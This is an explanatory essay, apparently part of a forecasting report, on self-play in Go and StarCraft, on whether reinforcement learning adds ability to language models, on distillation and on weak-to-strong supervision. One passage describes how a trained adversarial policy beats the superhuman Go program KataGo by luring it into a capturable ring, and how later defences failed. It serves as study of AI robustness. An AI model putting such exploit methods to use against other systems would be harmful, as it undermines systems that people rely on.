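AlphaStar also played without search. A Go program can work out the exact board position after any sequence of moves, but in StarCraft part of the map is hidden and each step offers about 10²⁶ possible actions.

### Whether the gains in Go levelled off

There is a limit to how well Go can be played, because the game is finite and perfect play exists, even though nobody knows what it looks like. The practical question is whether progress slowed long before that point. The version of AlphaGo Zero trained for 40 days was stronger than the one trained for 3 days, but its network was also twice as deep, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of longer training.

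KataGo, an open-source program that learns in a similar way, provides a longer record. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* that KataGo beat two strong earlier programs after its training had used 513 days of graphics-processor time, spread over many processors. One of those programs had already won all 20 of its games against leading professionals. By 2022 KataGo's training had used more than 15,000 days of processor time, about 29 times as much, and its newest networks were stronger still. Improvement therefore continued well past the human level. These figures don't show how much strength each doubling of compute added, so they can't establish whether the gains were steady or shrinking.

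A match in July 2026 gives a rough measure of the gap between KataGo and the best human player. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone handicap, worth about 17 points according to 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) ("Korean Go player Shin Jin-seo defeats the AI KataGo!"). KataGo had 20 seconds per move and had to stop calculating while Shin was thinking. Shin lost the first game badly, won the second by 4.5 points and won the deciding game. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* reported the series win as a first.

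Under those conditions, two stones were enough to make the contest close. Three games are too few for a precise estimate, and professionals have spent years studying with KataGo, so the human side of the comparison has changed too. Still, the handicap is a useful check on Elo ratings, because a program near perfect play could win more often by ever smaller margins, so its rating might climb while its lead in points hardly grew.

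### Strong on average, weak in places

Shin needed two extra stones to beat KataGo by playing well. One of Wang's colleagues, a Go expert but not a professional champion, gave a top-ranked KataGo bot nine extra stones and still won. A human professional with nine extra stones would beat practically anyone. The expert won by using a trick learned from an AI system that Wang and colleagues had built to beat KataGo.

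The adversary trained only on games against a fixed copy of KataGo, with about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%, sometimes until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is already superhuman. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

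The adversary is a poor Go player that amateurs beat easily. KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs, who beat the adversary, which beats KataGo. Elo ratings can't represent this cycle, because each player has a single rating and the higher-rated player is always the favorite. KataGo's rating describes its results against opponents who play more or less normally.

KataGo's developers tried to repair the weakness by starting a small share of its training games from positions of this kind. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. The repaired program beat the original adversary, but a newly trained one using a slightly different ring won 56% of its games against the May 2024 KataGo network, even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. The second defence alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, but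 a new adversary trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute still won 81% of its games, at a lower search setting. The third defence, using a different type of network, didn't help either.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that always faces an opponent with its own strength and habits may rarely encounter the strange positions that a bad player would create. In an idealised form of self-play, the program provably approaches a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but real training covers only a tiny part of the game. The result of a game can correct the program's misjudgement of a position only if that position comes up in training. Demonstrations with gaps cause the same problem, but here the system generated the incomplete data itself.

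KataGo is not superhuman by Cunningham's super-strong standard, which compares a system with the best person for each question, because an amateur would handle the ring positions better. That matters more to someone who wants to rely on a system in every case than to someone who wants its best ideas. AlphaStar's exploiters searched for such weaknesses during training, but its official games against people didn't test whether a determined opponent could find more by playing it repeatedly.

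### How far the lesson carries to other fields

Three features of Go made the training loop work. The program knew the rules exactly, so its search could calculate the consequences of every move without error. Practice games were easy to generate, and the 40-day run used 29 million of them. The opponent also improved at the same rate as the learner.

The last feature matters because a learner gains little from games whose results are nearly always the same. Self-play keeps the results uncertain however strong the program gets. Some agents in AlphaStar's league chose opponents using a formula that favours those they beat about half the time.

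Later systems relaxed some of these requirements. AlphaZero applied the same method to chess and shogi, and MuZero extended it to Atari games by learning a model to plan with instead of being given the rules. Both still had a clear score and unlimited practice. In their announcement, *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) suggested that similar techniques could help with structured problems such as protein folding and the search for new materials. Dean notes that AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-folding system, doesn't seem to descend from AlphaGo despite its name.

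Where DeepMind did apply the method to practical problems, Dean reports smaller-sounding gains of about 4% in video compression for YouTube and in allocating memory on chips, and 5% to 30% in systems specialised for problems such as chip layout and sorting routines. Nobody can convert these percentages into Elo points. A compression method that engineers have refined for years may have only a few per cent left to gain, so a 4% improvement could be close to the maximum or far from it. These results do show that passing the previous best doesn't imply a lead like AlphaGo Zero's.

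A forecaster should therefore ask what would replace the search and the final score in a new field. Go is a reasonable precedent if researchers can check a result easily and try again millions of times, but a much weaker one if each trial takes a month in a laboratory or the score is someone's opinion.

### What the demonstrators' level predicted

In both Go and StarCraft, imitation alone seems to have left the system weaker than many of the players it learned from. AlphaStar, the StarCraft system, is the clearer case because it was rated on the same scale as those players. After the general imitation stage, Vinyals and colleagues trained it further on 16,000 winning games by players rated above 6,200. This raised one agent's win rate against a built-in opponent from 87% to 96%, but the resulting agents' ratings averaged 3,699, about 2,500 points below the cutoff for those players.

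AlphaStar's final agents averaged about 6,050, which happens to be close to the level of those strongest demonstrators. The main agents improved steadily throughout the 44 days of training, so their results don't support the conclusion that reinforcement learning recovers the teachers' full ability and then stops. Go provides stronger evidence against such a limit. AlphaGo Master began with human games and then beat the best professionals 60 times in a row. AlphaGo Zero, which had no demonstrators, became stronger still.

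The demonstrators' skill therefore helped somewhat to predict how well a system would do after imitation, but was almost no help in predicting how good it would eventually become through self-play. The variety of their play had a more lasting effect in StarCraft, where the agents needed human strategies to discover what was worth practising. When a system surpasses its demonstrators through self-play, evaluators should focus less on how good the demonstrators were and more on how the system generates new situations and how its handling of them is scored.

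## Whether reinforcement learning adds ability to language models

AlphaGo Zero learned from a search that usually found better moves than its network proposed. Developers of language models usually apply reinforcement learning without such a search, on mathematics or programming problems whose answers a program can check. The model therefore produces every success it learns from, so this training may only make it more consistent at what its base model could already do.

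If reinforcement learning raises a model's single-attempt accuracy from 40% to 70%, the model may have learned to solve new problems, or it may now reliably solve problems it used to solve only occasionally. To tell these apart, researchers give the model many attempts at each problem, both before and after training.

### Counting attempts

If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is

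$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

| Success rate per attempt | pass@1 | pass@256 | pass@4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.92 | over 0.99 |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.23 | 0.98 |
| 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.025 | 0.34 |

A model can be very unlikely to solve either of two problems in one attempt but have very different chances of solving them over 256 attempts. Its probability of at least one success can be 0.92 on one problem and 0.025 on the other.

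Nobody knows *p* exactly, so researchers make *n* attempts at a problem and count the successes, *c*. They then work out what share of all possible groups of *k* attempts contains at least one success, and average the result over the problems:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

Sharpening and expansion should produce different curves as *k* grows. Suppose a base model solves each of ten problems 1% of the time. After RL, it solves nine of them 90% of the time and never solves the tenth. Its average success rate on one attempt has risen from 1% to 81%. With 256 attempts, however, the base model averages 92% and the trained model only 90%, because the base model can still solve the tenth problem. Researchers call this a crossover. If RL had added solutions that the base model almost never finds, the trained model would still be ahead with 256 attempts.

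A crossover describes an average over problems, though. In this example, the base model still scores higher at large *k* even though training made nine out of ten problems far easier.

### Impossible within a budget

Whether a base model can solve a problem depends on how many attempts it gets. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that even random tokens would eventually produce a correct solution, given astronomically many attempts. They therefore rely on practical numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024. Their sampler also discarded the least likely tokens at each step, which together held roughly 5% of the probability. This made some texts impossible to generate, though a different sampler setting would allow them.

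A run of failures doesn't prove that the success rate is zero. At 95% confidence, the rate could still be as high as 1.2% after 256 failures with no successes, or 4.6% after 64.

Lucky guesses create the opposite error. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that many of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random 256 times would have a 23% chance of guessing the right answer at least once. To check for lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read the successful attempts at problems that the models rarely solved. In GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the base model and the trained model each solved 25 such problems. The researchers found at least one sound solution for 24 of the base model's problems and 23 of the trained model's. The AIME gave them only a handful of cases, but most of those also included sound reasoning.

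### Base models that catch up

The dispute began with these comparisons, which Yue and colleagues published in April 2025. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions that other groups had trained with RL. Most of those versions were trained with GRPO, a method that has the model attempt each problem several times and rewards each attempt relative to the average for that problem.

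On all six mathematics benchmarks, the trained models led with one attempt per problem (*k* = 1), but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds of attempts. On one benchmark, Minerva, the largest base model was about 9 points ahead at *k* = 128. Two other trained models, known for strong AIME results, led by nearly 30% at *k* = 1 but also fell behind as *k* increased. The base models already assigned a fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions. Yue and colleagues concluded that current RL methods sharpen the base model's existing abilities without adding new ones, and that the base model sets an upper bound on what these methods can achieve.

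Some of these benchmarks are very small. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so a single problem moves the score by 3.3 points.

Later in 2025, NVIDIA researchers replied in ProRL (short for prolonged reinforcement learning) that earlier runs had stopped too soon and covered too few kinds of problems. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mixture that included mathematics, code and logic puzzles. They reported that it stayed ahead of its base model at large *k* on some tasks, including some that the base model had failed on every attempt.

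Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, independently compared the ProRL model with its base on 1,060 competition mathematics problems and got a less favourable result. The ProRL model solved about 72% on a single attempt, against 60% for the base model, but with 128 attempts at each problem, its score was 2.1 percentage points lower than the base model's. This weakens the claim that longer training removes the crossover. The comparison doesn't test the claim about logic puzzles, where the base model started out much weaker.

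### Which crossovers survive a statistical test

Researchers had usually identified crossovers by looking at two curves on a plot. Pass@100 and pass@101 reuse the same attempts, so the points on each curve aren't independent, and separate error bars at each *k* can't show that the difference between the models changes sign. Yang instead calculates a band that should contain the whole difference curve 95% of the time, and counts a crossover only if the entire band lies above zero at some small *k* and below zero at some larger one.

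Yang applied this test to nine public RL models, with responses limited to between 3,000 and 16,000 tokens. Only one passed, and it no longer did after a correction for the number of comparisons. The nine included four models that Yue and colleagues had used as leading examples of sharpening. All four curves crossed on the plot, but three of the crossings could have been noise.

A crossover may be real even if the test results don't support it. In Yang's simulations, a test with 1,000 problems and 256 attempts at each would detect the ProRL model's loss at the 16,000-token limit only 21% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 8,000 problems. Adding problems helps much more than adding attempts per problem. For another model, DeepScaleR, with a total of about a million attempts, a test with 4,000 problems and 128 attempts at each would detect the loss 88% of the time, compared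 with 49% for 1,000 problems and 512 attempts at each.

The limit on response length mattered as much as the statistics. Base models often write longer, less focused solutions, and a solution that hits the token limit before reaching an answer counts as wrong. Yang tested DeepScaleR and its base model on the same 1,000 problems at three length limits.

| Token limit | Base model's responses cut off | DeepScaleR's responses cut off | DeepScaleR's lead at *k* = 1 | Lead at the largest *k* tested | Crossover |
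|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 points | +0.5 (*k* = 64) | None |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 | −1.1 (*k* = 256) | Visible, not supported |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 | −1.5 (*k* = 64) | Supported |

More than half of the 19-point lead disappeared when both models had enough tokens to finish their responses. On programming problems, a very tight limit instead put the trained models at a disadvantage. At 8,000 tokens, DeepScaleR and ProRL beat their base model on a single attempt, and neither showed a supported crossover. At 2,000 tokens, more of their responses than of the base model's hit the limit, and both fell behind at every *k*. Two groups that used different token limits without reporting them could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same pair of models.

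The cleanest comparison uses the 1,060 competition problems, none of which appear in DeepScaleR's training set, with a limit of 32,000 tokens and 128 attempts. For each trained model, Yang reports the number of lost problems, which the base model solved at least once and the trained model never did. The number of newly solved problems can be calculated from that number and the overall difference in problems solved.

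| Trained model | Newly solved | Lost | Difference at *k* = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | 12 | 33 | −2.0 points |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | 11 | 33 | −2.1 |
| AceReason, 7 billion | 22 | 14 | +0.8 |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | 21 | 22 | −0.1 |

The two smaller models have supported crossovers, which begin somewhere between about 10 and 60 attempts, but the two larger ones don't. Every model in the table both gained and lost problems, so neither "RL only sharpens" nor "RL expands" describes any of them well. Luck affects both columns, since a model that solves a problem on 0.5% of attempts will fail all 128 more than half the time. AceReason's small lead at *k* = 128 is within the margin of error, so it doesn't establish that RL expanded the model's ability.

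### How a model loses a problem it could solve

Yang found that RL can have opposite effects on problems that the base model solves equally often. The ProRL model's base solved each of two AIME problems 14 times in 128 attempts. After training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other 0 times. Yang split the attempts into two halves and found the same contrast in both, so chance doesn't explain it. The usual explanation of a crossover, that RL makes easy problems easier and hard problems harder, doesn't account for this difference.

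On average, RL improved performance on hard problems too. For the two smaller models, the late losses came from the 3% of problems in the "lost" column, which Yang calls locked. Removing these problems makes both crossovers disappear. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because removing a model's failures is bound to improve its score. However, removing the same number of equally hard problems, chosen without looking at the trained model's results, left the crossovers in place. Some problems are probably locked only by chance. If a model has a 1 in 128 chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and training doesn't change that, it will fail all of the next 128 attempts about 37% of the time.

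More than 99% of the attempts at locked problems finished normally and gave an answer, so neither the token limit nor the format explains the failures. In the two smaller models, 51% to 58% of these attempts converged on the same wrong answer, compared with 32% on similarly hard problems that the models still sometimes solved. In half the cases, it was also the base model's most common wrong answer. On one problem, the correct answer was 179/250, but 125 of 128 attempts gave 89/125. The written reasoning included the observation that leads to the correct answer, that two regions overlap, but then returned to the simpler calculation.

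Yang also gave the ProRL model the first part of a correct solution written by its base model and let it continue. Given the first 128 tokens, it never reached the right answer in 288 attempts. Given 4,096 tokens, which is nearly the whole solution in these cases, it succeeded 17% of the time.

Sharpening therefore has the same weakness as the vote among chess players, which keeps any mistake that most of the players share. If all of a model's sampled attempts at a problem fail, training has no correct answer to reinforce in place of the model's most common wrong one.

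To compare training methods, Yang trained five versions of one base model with 1.5 billion parameters. Four used GRPO with slightly different settings, and the fifth learned by imitation from 1,405 written reference solutions. Yang tested them on 3,000 new problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at each of the 700 hardest.

On a single attempt, one of the GRPO versions scored 23 points higher than the base model, and the imitator scored 12 points higher. All four GRPO versions fell behind the base model at around *k* = 200 attempts and were still behind at 4,096, by 10 to 17 problems out of 3,000. Only one of these four crossovers passes Yang's strict test. The imitator never fell behind the base model and was 24 problems ahead of it at 4,096 attempts.

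The imitator's success fits the view that new ability has to come from outside the model, because the reference solutions contained steps that the base model might never have sampled. The GRPO versions learned only from their own attempts, which were marked right or wrong. They also lost more variety than the imitator did. The base model gave about 18 different answers per problem, the imitator about 9 and the GRPO versions about 4.

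But the losses are tiny compared with the gains. Someone who makes one or ten attempts is much better off with a GRPO version. The base model's advantage appears only after about 200 attempts, and only if there is a way to pick out the one correct answer among them.

Yang's predictions from 256 attempts also failed to identify which versions would be ahead at 4,096. A problem with a success rate of one in a thousand and one with a rate of one in a hundred thousand will both usually produce no successes in 256 attempts, but the chances of at least one success in 4,096 attempts are 98% and 4%. Evaluators therefore have to run thousands of attempts to support a claim about performance at that scale.

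### What changes inside the model

Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked inside small models for the source of the gain. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features, each of which tends to respond to one recognisable kind of text. In their main experiment, RL strengthened features for arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks and the start of a new reasoning step, and weakened features for the people, objects and units in a problem.

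Each answer received two scores. The strict score is for correct answers in the format that training rewards, and the lenient score is for correct answers in any format. A short RL run raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5%, but the lenient score only from 27.5% to 30.8%, so most of the apparent gain was in formatting. Strengthening the same features in the base model, without training, raised the strict score to 19.2%.

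Another 2,000 steps of training raised the lenient score from 30.0% to 40.8%, a gain that formatting can't explain. The format features changed mostly in the first 50 steps, while reasoning improved more slowly. This supports part of the ProRL argument, since a study that stops early will mainly measure the change in formatting.

Part of a trained model's lead at *k* = 1 may therefore come from following the expected format. Yue and colleagues gave their base models no worked examples in the prompt. When Du and colleagues added such examples, a base model's score on GSM8K rose from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching the 76.0% after RL. On MATH-500, a harder set, the examples raised its score from 36.0% to 45.2%, well short of the trained model's 61.4%.

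Du and colleagues also found 29 GSM8K problems that a base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely token, but got right after RL. Given 64 attempts, the base model solved all 29. This is clear sharpening, but the problems were easy. The base model already solved them 23.5% of the time on average, so the result provides little evidence about problems near the limit of its ability.

### Searching for information

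Zhai, Shao and colleagues argued in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (April 2026) that the pessimistic results apply to self-contained problems and not to tasks in which a model uses tools. Their 7-billion-parameter model could search a small set of paragraphs up to five times before answering. The most demanding questions required two searches in sequence. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the model first had to look up who directed the film. If a model is allowed only one search per attempt, more attempts can't replace the second search.

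One copy of the model trained with RL on 200 questions, and another learned to imitate scripted expert searches for the same questions. Each model then made 64 attempts at each of 100 new two-step questions. The base model solved 77 at least once, the RL model 81 and the imitator 73.

The RL model solved five questions that the base model never solved, and failed one that the base model did solve. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 22% of the time, so the result is too weak to establish that RL added ability. The RL model also solved nine questions that the imitator missed, while the imitator solved one that the RL model missed. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance only about 2% of the time, but this comparison with imitation doesn't show that RL went beyond the base model.

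On a second set of questions, which needed two unrelated searches, the RL model also beat the base model 5 to 1. The two sets combined give 10 to 2, and chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time. Nobody planned this test in advance, so it is a reason to run a larger study but should not count as a finding.

On a single attempt at the two-step questions, the RL model did slightly worse than the base model (33.5% against 36.3%), and it took the lead only as the number of attempts, *k*, grew. Yue and colleagues found the opposite pattern. The RL model's searches also stayed varied, with about 45 different sequences per question in 64 attempts, compared with 40 for the base model and 15 for the imitator, whereas the variety of answers had collapsed in the GRPO runs on mathematics.

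Zhai and colleagues formally define expansion as solving a problem the base model couldn't solve in any number of attempts. Their 64 attempts can't establish that, since a model that succeeds 1% of the time fails all 64 slightly more than half the time. They also describe the mechanism as reweighting, in which RL shifts probability towards strategies the base model already used. In all five newly solved questions, the base model had found the right first paragraph but failed to use it properly in the next search. In the terms used here, RL sharpened one step, which may have brought a few complete solutions within a practical number of attempts.

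Imitation did badly here and well in Yang's experiment, probably because the demonstrations differed. Zhai and colleagues built one demonstration per question from a fixed template, which narrowed the model's searches. Yang's model imitated 1,405 solutions to different mathematics problems. How RL compares with imitation depends heavily on the demonstrations.

### Problems with no success to learn from

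GRPO has a built-in reason to miss the hardest problems. It gives each attempt in a group a weight of

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma}$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 otherwise, $\bar r$ is the group's average and σ is the standard deviation. If one attempt in eight succeeds, it gets a weight of about +2.6 and each failure gets about −0.4, so training strongly favours the rare success. If all eight fail, every weight is zero and the reward teaches the model nothing about that problem. (In practice, a tiny constant added to σ avoids dividing by zero.) At a success rate of 1%, a group of eight contains a success about 8% of the time. At 0.01%, it does so less than once in a thousand groups.

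Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to get around this in June 2026. Each of their three rounds had these steps:

1. The model makes 256 attempts at every training problem, which shows how hard each one is for that particular model.
2. A teacher model writes solutions to 20 to 43 problems near the edge of what the model can solve, and the model learns to imitate them.
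3. GRPO then trains the model on a range of problems chosen by difficulty.

Averaged over five models, the new method raised pass@256 by 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary RL lowered it by 0.5. The new method solved 226 of the 538 test problems that the base models had left unsolved after 256 attempts. It failed on about 38 that they had solved, too few for luck to explain the difference.

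The gain isn't evidence about RL alone, because the teacher's solutions added outside information. The study didn't test a model that learned from the teacher without RL, so we can't tell how much each contributed. A few dozen solutions is a very small number for such a gain, and they may have worked mainly by showing the models a more productive style of reasoning.

Some base scores are also suspiciously low. One model that DeepSeek had already trained for long reasoning solved none of the AIME 2024 problems on the first attempt and only 17% within 256 attempts. A short response limit or an unsuitable prompt could cause this, and Cai and colleagues don't state a response limit. If either did, part of the gain may have come from shorter or better-formatted answers, as in Yang's test of DeepScaleR at 8,000 tokens.

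Their results for ordinary RL also vary widely around the average of −0.5. Ordinary RL lowered one model's pass@256 on MATH-500 from 73.6% to 55.4%, but it raised another's on AIME 2025 from 12.2% to 36.7%, slightly more than the new method did.

### Combining familiar skills

RL is more likely to teach a model to combine familiar steps in new ways than to create an ability from nothing, which few people expect. Making each step more reliable can make a long task feasible, but the model also has to choose the right steps.

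*How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) trained models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player must reach a target number using each of the given numbers once. With 4, 3, 2 and 2 and a target of 16, one answer is 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. The training puzzles had three or four numbers. With 32 attempts, the models solved 68% to 75% of puzzles with five numbers and 41% to 45% of those with six.

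A stricter test excluded every puzzle of the form A ÷ B + C from the training set, along with all its four-number extensions. The model still learned to solve such puzzles. The base model could write expressions of this form but hardly ever did so when a puzzle needed one, even with 512 times the training budget. RL taught the model when to use a pattern it could already produce. This is some of the best evidence that RL without a teacher can lead to new combinations, though only on a small, artificial task.

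The new skills were uneven. The smallest model answered correctly 88% of the time when it used division to join two equally complicated halves, but 61% of the time for forms such as A ÷ (B − C ÷ D). Park and colleagues suggest that the latter forms are harder because the model writes from left to right and must commit to the first division before working out the bracket.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, studied what a model must be trained on to combine skills. They trained one copy of a model on single data-structure operations, such as inserting an item into a list or deleting one, and another copy on sequences of these operations. Training on single operations improved performance on those but helped little with sequences, while training on sequences improved both.

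The gap was widest when a task split into branches whose results the model later had to merge. Every model performed the single steps almost perfectly, but as the full tasks grew, the success rate of the copy trained on single steps soon fell to nearly zero. The copy trained on full tasks did much better but also declined sharply. Success on single steps therefore poorly predicts success on full tasks, as it did for the imitators that could recall two facts but often failed to combine them.

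He and colleagues also compared RL with imitation of step-by-step solutions generated by a program. The model trained by imitation did well on tasks of the size it had trained on but much worse on larger ones, where RL held up better. Imitation did better than RL in Yang's experiment, but that experiment tested new problems of a similar kind rather than longer ones.

### Which models and tasks the studies cover

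Almost all of these results come from open models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading commercial systems. The controlled runs are also short, with Yang's lasting 100 to 132 updates and Zhai and colleagues' lasting 1,000 steps on a single graphics processor. DeepScaleR and ProRL trained for 17 to 30 times as many steps as Yang's runs, but they are finished public models, so nobody can separate the effect of training length from the effects of their data and settings.

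It isn't clear in which direction the omission biases the results. Du and colleagues saw reasoning improve only with longer training, and in Yang's tests the 7-billion-parameter models lost less at large *k* than the smaller ones. Both results suggest that small, short experiments understate what RL can add. But longer training also gives a model more time to settle on wrong answers, and Yang's larger models differed from the smaller ones in training as well as size. Outsiders can't repeat the test on most leading commercial models because the developers don't release the base models.

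The tasks are also narrow. Nearly all have one short answer that a program can check quickly, and a model can attempt them hundreds of times at little cost. Running 4,096 attempts at a task that takes a model several hours would be too expensive, and the base model may fail every attempt that researchers can afford. Pass@k would then show that RL had expanded the set of tasks the model can solve, but not whether RL had taught it something new or had made it reliable enough at familiar steps to complete a long series of them.

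## Whether students and self-trained models keep improving

A model trained on outcome rewards learns nothing about a problem it never solves, but another model can provide the solution. In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher model's outputs. A strong teacher can raise the student far above the level it would reach by practising alone, but imitation doesn't train the student to surpass the teacher. A student may still surpass a weak teacher, and some models improve by training on their own filtered outputs.

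### Students of stronger teachers

In 2024, Google DeepMind researchers tested how much of a chess engine's strength a network could learn without search. They used the engine Stockfish 16 to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in 10 million Lichess games, which gave about 15 billion training examples. A network with 270 million parameters learned to predict these estimates, then played whichever move it rated highest. It reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, a grandmaster-level rating. Its rating against other bots was about 2300, and it finished roughly 400 points behind Stockfish in the team's own tournament.

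This network plays far better than most of the Lichess players whose games supplied its training positions, but worse than Stockfish, the engine that labeled them. Because it learned from Stockfish's labels, it is a good but incomplete copy of a stronger player. It exceeds its demonstrations only if the Lichess players are counted as its teachers. A later version of the paper concluded that perfect distillation was still out of reach.

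DeepSeek published the best-known comparison of distillation with direct reinforcement learning (RL) in January 2025. It trained one copy of a 32-billion-parameter base model with RL for more than 10,000 steps, and another to imitate about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, its much larger reasoning model. On the 2024 AIME, the RL copy solved 47.0% of the problems on a single attempt and the distilled copy solved 72.6%. R1 solved 79.8%, so the distilled copy came close to R1 but did not surpass it.

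Two months later, a team at ByteDance and Tsinghua University brought the same base model to 50% with a better RL recipe, DAPO, in about half as many steps. This showed that RL could get more from that model than DeepSeek had, but the better recipe closed only a small part of the gap. The comparison also leaves out the resources used to create the teacher. R1 had learned by RL, so the imitator benefited from RL indirectly. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going further may still require stronger base models and more RL.

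Yue and colleagues, who reported the pass@k crossovers, found that distillation can give a model reasoning patterns its base model did not have, which RL on the model's own attempts does not. A distilled model that beats its base model at any number of attempts is weak evidence of self-improvement, because the new patterns may have come from the teacher.

### Students of weaker teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, reversed the arrangement and had weak models teach strong ones. They meant this as a stand-in for people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The test needs three models:

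1. A small model, the weak supervisor, trains on correct labels for a task.
2. A large model, the student, trains on labels that the supervisor produced, including its mistakes.
3. Another copy of the large model trains on correct labels. Its score is the ceiling.

The measure is the share of the performance gap recovered (PGR), which the research group EleutherAI writes as

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak}}$$

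Suppose the supervisor scores 60%, the student 72% and the ceiling model 90%. The student has recovered 12 of the 30 points between supervisor and ceiling, so its PGR is 0.4. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly, mistakes included, would get 0, and one that did as well as if it had been trained on correct labels would get 1. PGR doesn't measure the absolute size of the gain. With scores of 88%, 89% and 90%, the PGR is 0.5, although the student is only one point better than its supervisor.

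GPT-4 outperformed its supervisor in these experiments. OpenAI, where Burns and colleagues worked, reports that GPT-4 supervised by a GPT-2-level model typically performed somewhere between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 on language tasks. That result used an extra training term that encourages the student to be confident even when it disagrees with the supervisor. With plain fine-tuning, Burns and colleagues were still far from recovering the strong model's full abilities.

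GPT-4, the student, had learned most of what it needed before the experiment began, and the labels mainly indicated which task to do. A large gain over a weak supervisor is therefore mostly evidence of what the student already knew. The gain is also bounded, because a student trained on faulty labels should usually do no better than one trained on correct labels.

### How a student corrects its teacher

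If training rewards the student for matching the teacher's labels, why doesn't it learn the mistakes as well? Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, prove one answer for a simplified image-recognition problem. Each image contains easy clues, hard clues or both, along with irrelevant background. In a photo of a dog, the face might be an easy clue and the tail a hard one. The correction then works roughly like this:

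1. The weak teacher can recognise faces but not tails. It labels photos with a face correctly and does no better than chance on photos that show only a tail.
2. Many photos show both. The teacher labels these correctly because of the face, but the tail is in the picture too.
3. The student is able to recognise tails, so it learns from these photos that a tail also means "dog".
4. It can then classify the tail-only photos correctly, including those that the teacher got wrong.

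If 10% of the photos show only a hard clue, the teacher gets about half of them wrong, so its overall error is 5%. The student's error can fall close to zero. The photos with both clues are essential because they connect the clue the teacher knows to the one it doesn't. The variety that matters here is within the examples, since one teacher with one consistent weakness is enough.

When data are plentiful, the student makes this correction early in training, while it still disagrees with some of the teacher's labels. Oh and colleagues found that training until the student matched every label brought its error back to nearly the teacher's level. With less data, the student may do well or badly after fitting every label, depending on how many examples it has.

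Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, describe two other ways a student can beat its teacher. If the teacher has fitted random noise in its training data, a student with a stronger penalty on complicated solutions can smooth some of that noise away. In their basic linear model, the student can't beat the teacher this way if the teacher's penalty was already at or above its best setting, because too little noise remains. However, a student whose assumptions suit the task better can beat even a well-tuned teacher.

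The third route is closest to the GPT-4 experiment. In it, part of the task is easy and specific, and the rest relies on a harder skill that many tasks share. A student that acquired the harder skill in earlier training can learn the easy part from the teacher and keep that skill, even though the teacher could never have learned it.

### How far the correction can go

Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a limit that explains why too much training spoils the gain. In simplified notation,

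$$E_{\text{student}} \ge E_{\text{teacher}} - C\sqrt{D}$$

Here each *E* is a model's error against the truth, *D* is the disagreement between student and teacher, and *C* is a constant. The student can improve on the teacher only by disagreeing with it, but training reduces that disagreement. If *D* falls to a quarter of its earlier value, the largest possible gain halves. Disagreement doesn't guarantee a gain, since a matching upper limit allows the student to be worse than its teacher by up to the same amount. The theorem doesn't specify *C*, so a forecaster can't use it to calculate a ceiling for a real model.

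Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably*, obtain an exact number for a much simpler kind of model. Their networks have a first layer of random, fixed detectors, and training adjusts only how the network combines the detectors' outputs. The teacher has few detectors and the student has very many. If an error of 1 means doing no better than always answering zero, then

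$$E_{\text{student}} \ge \tfrac{3}{4}\,E_{\text{teacher}}^2$$

A teacher with an error of 0.1 could have a student with an error as low as 0.0075, about 13 times lower. Later students, each taught by the one before, can reduce the error by at most another factor of three. Medvedev and colleagues show that however long the chain of students, the last one's error is at least a quarter of the square of the first teacher's error, or 0.0025 in this example. If every student could teach the next as successfully as the first teacher did, the second student's error might already be about 0.00004, and the third's much lower.

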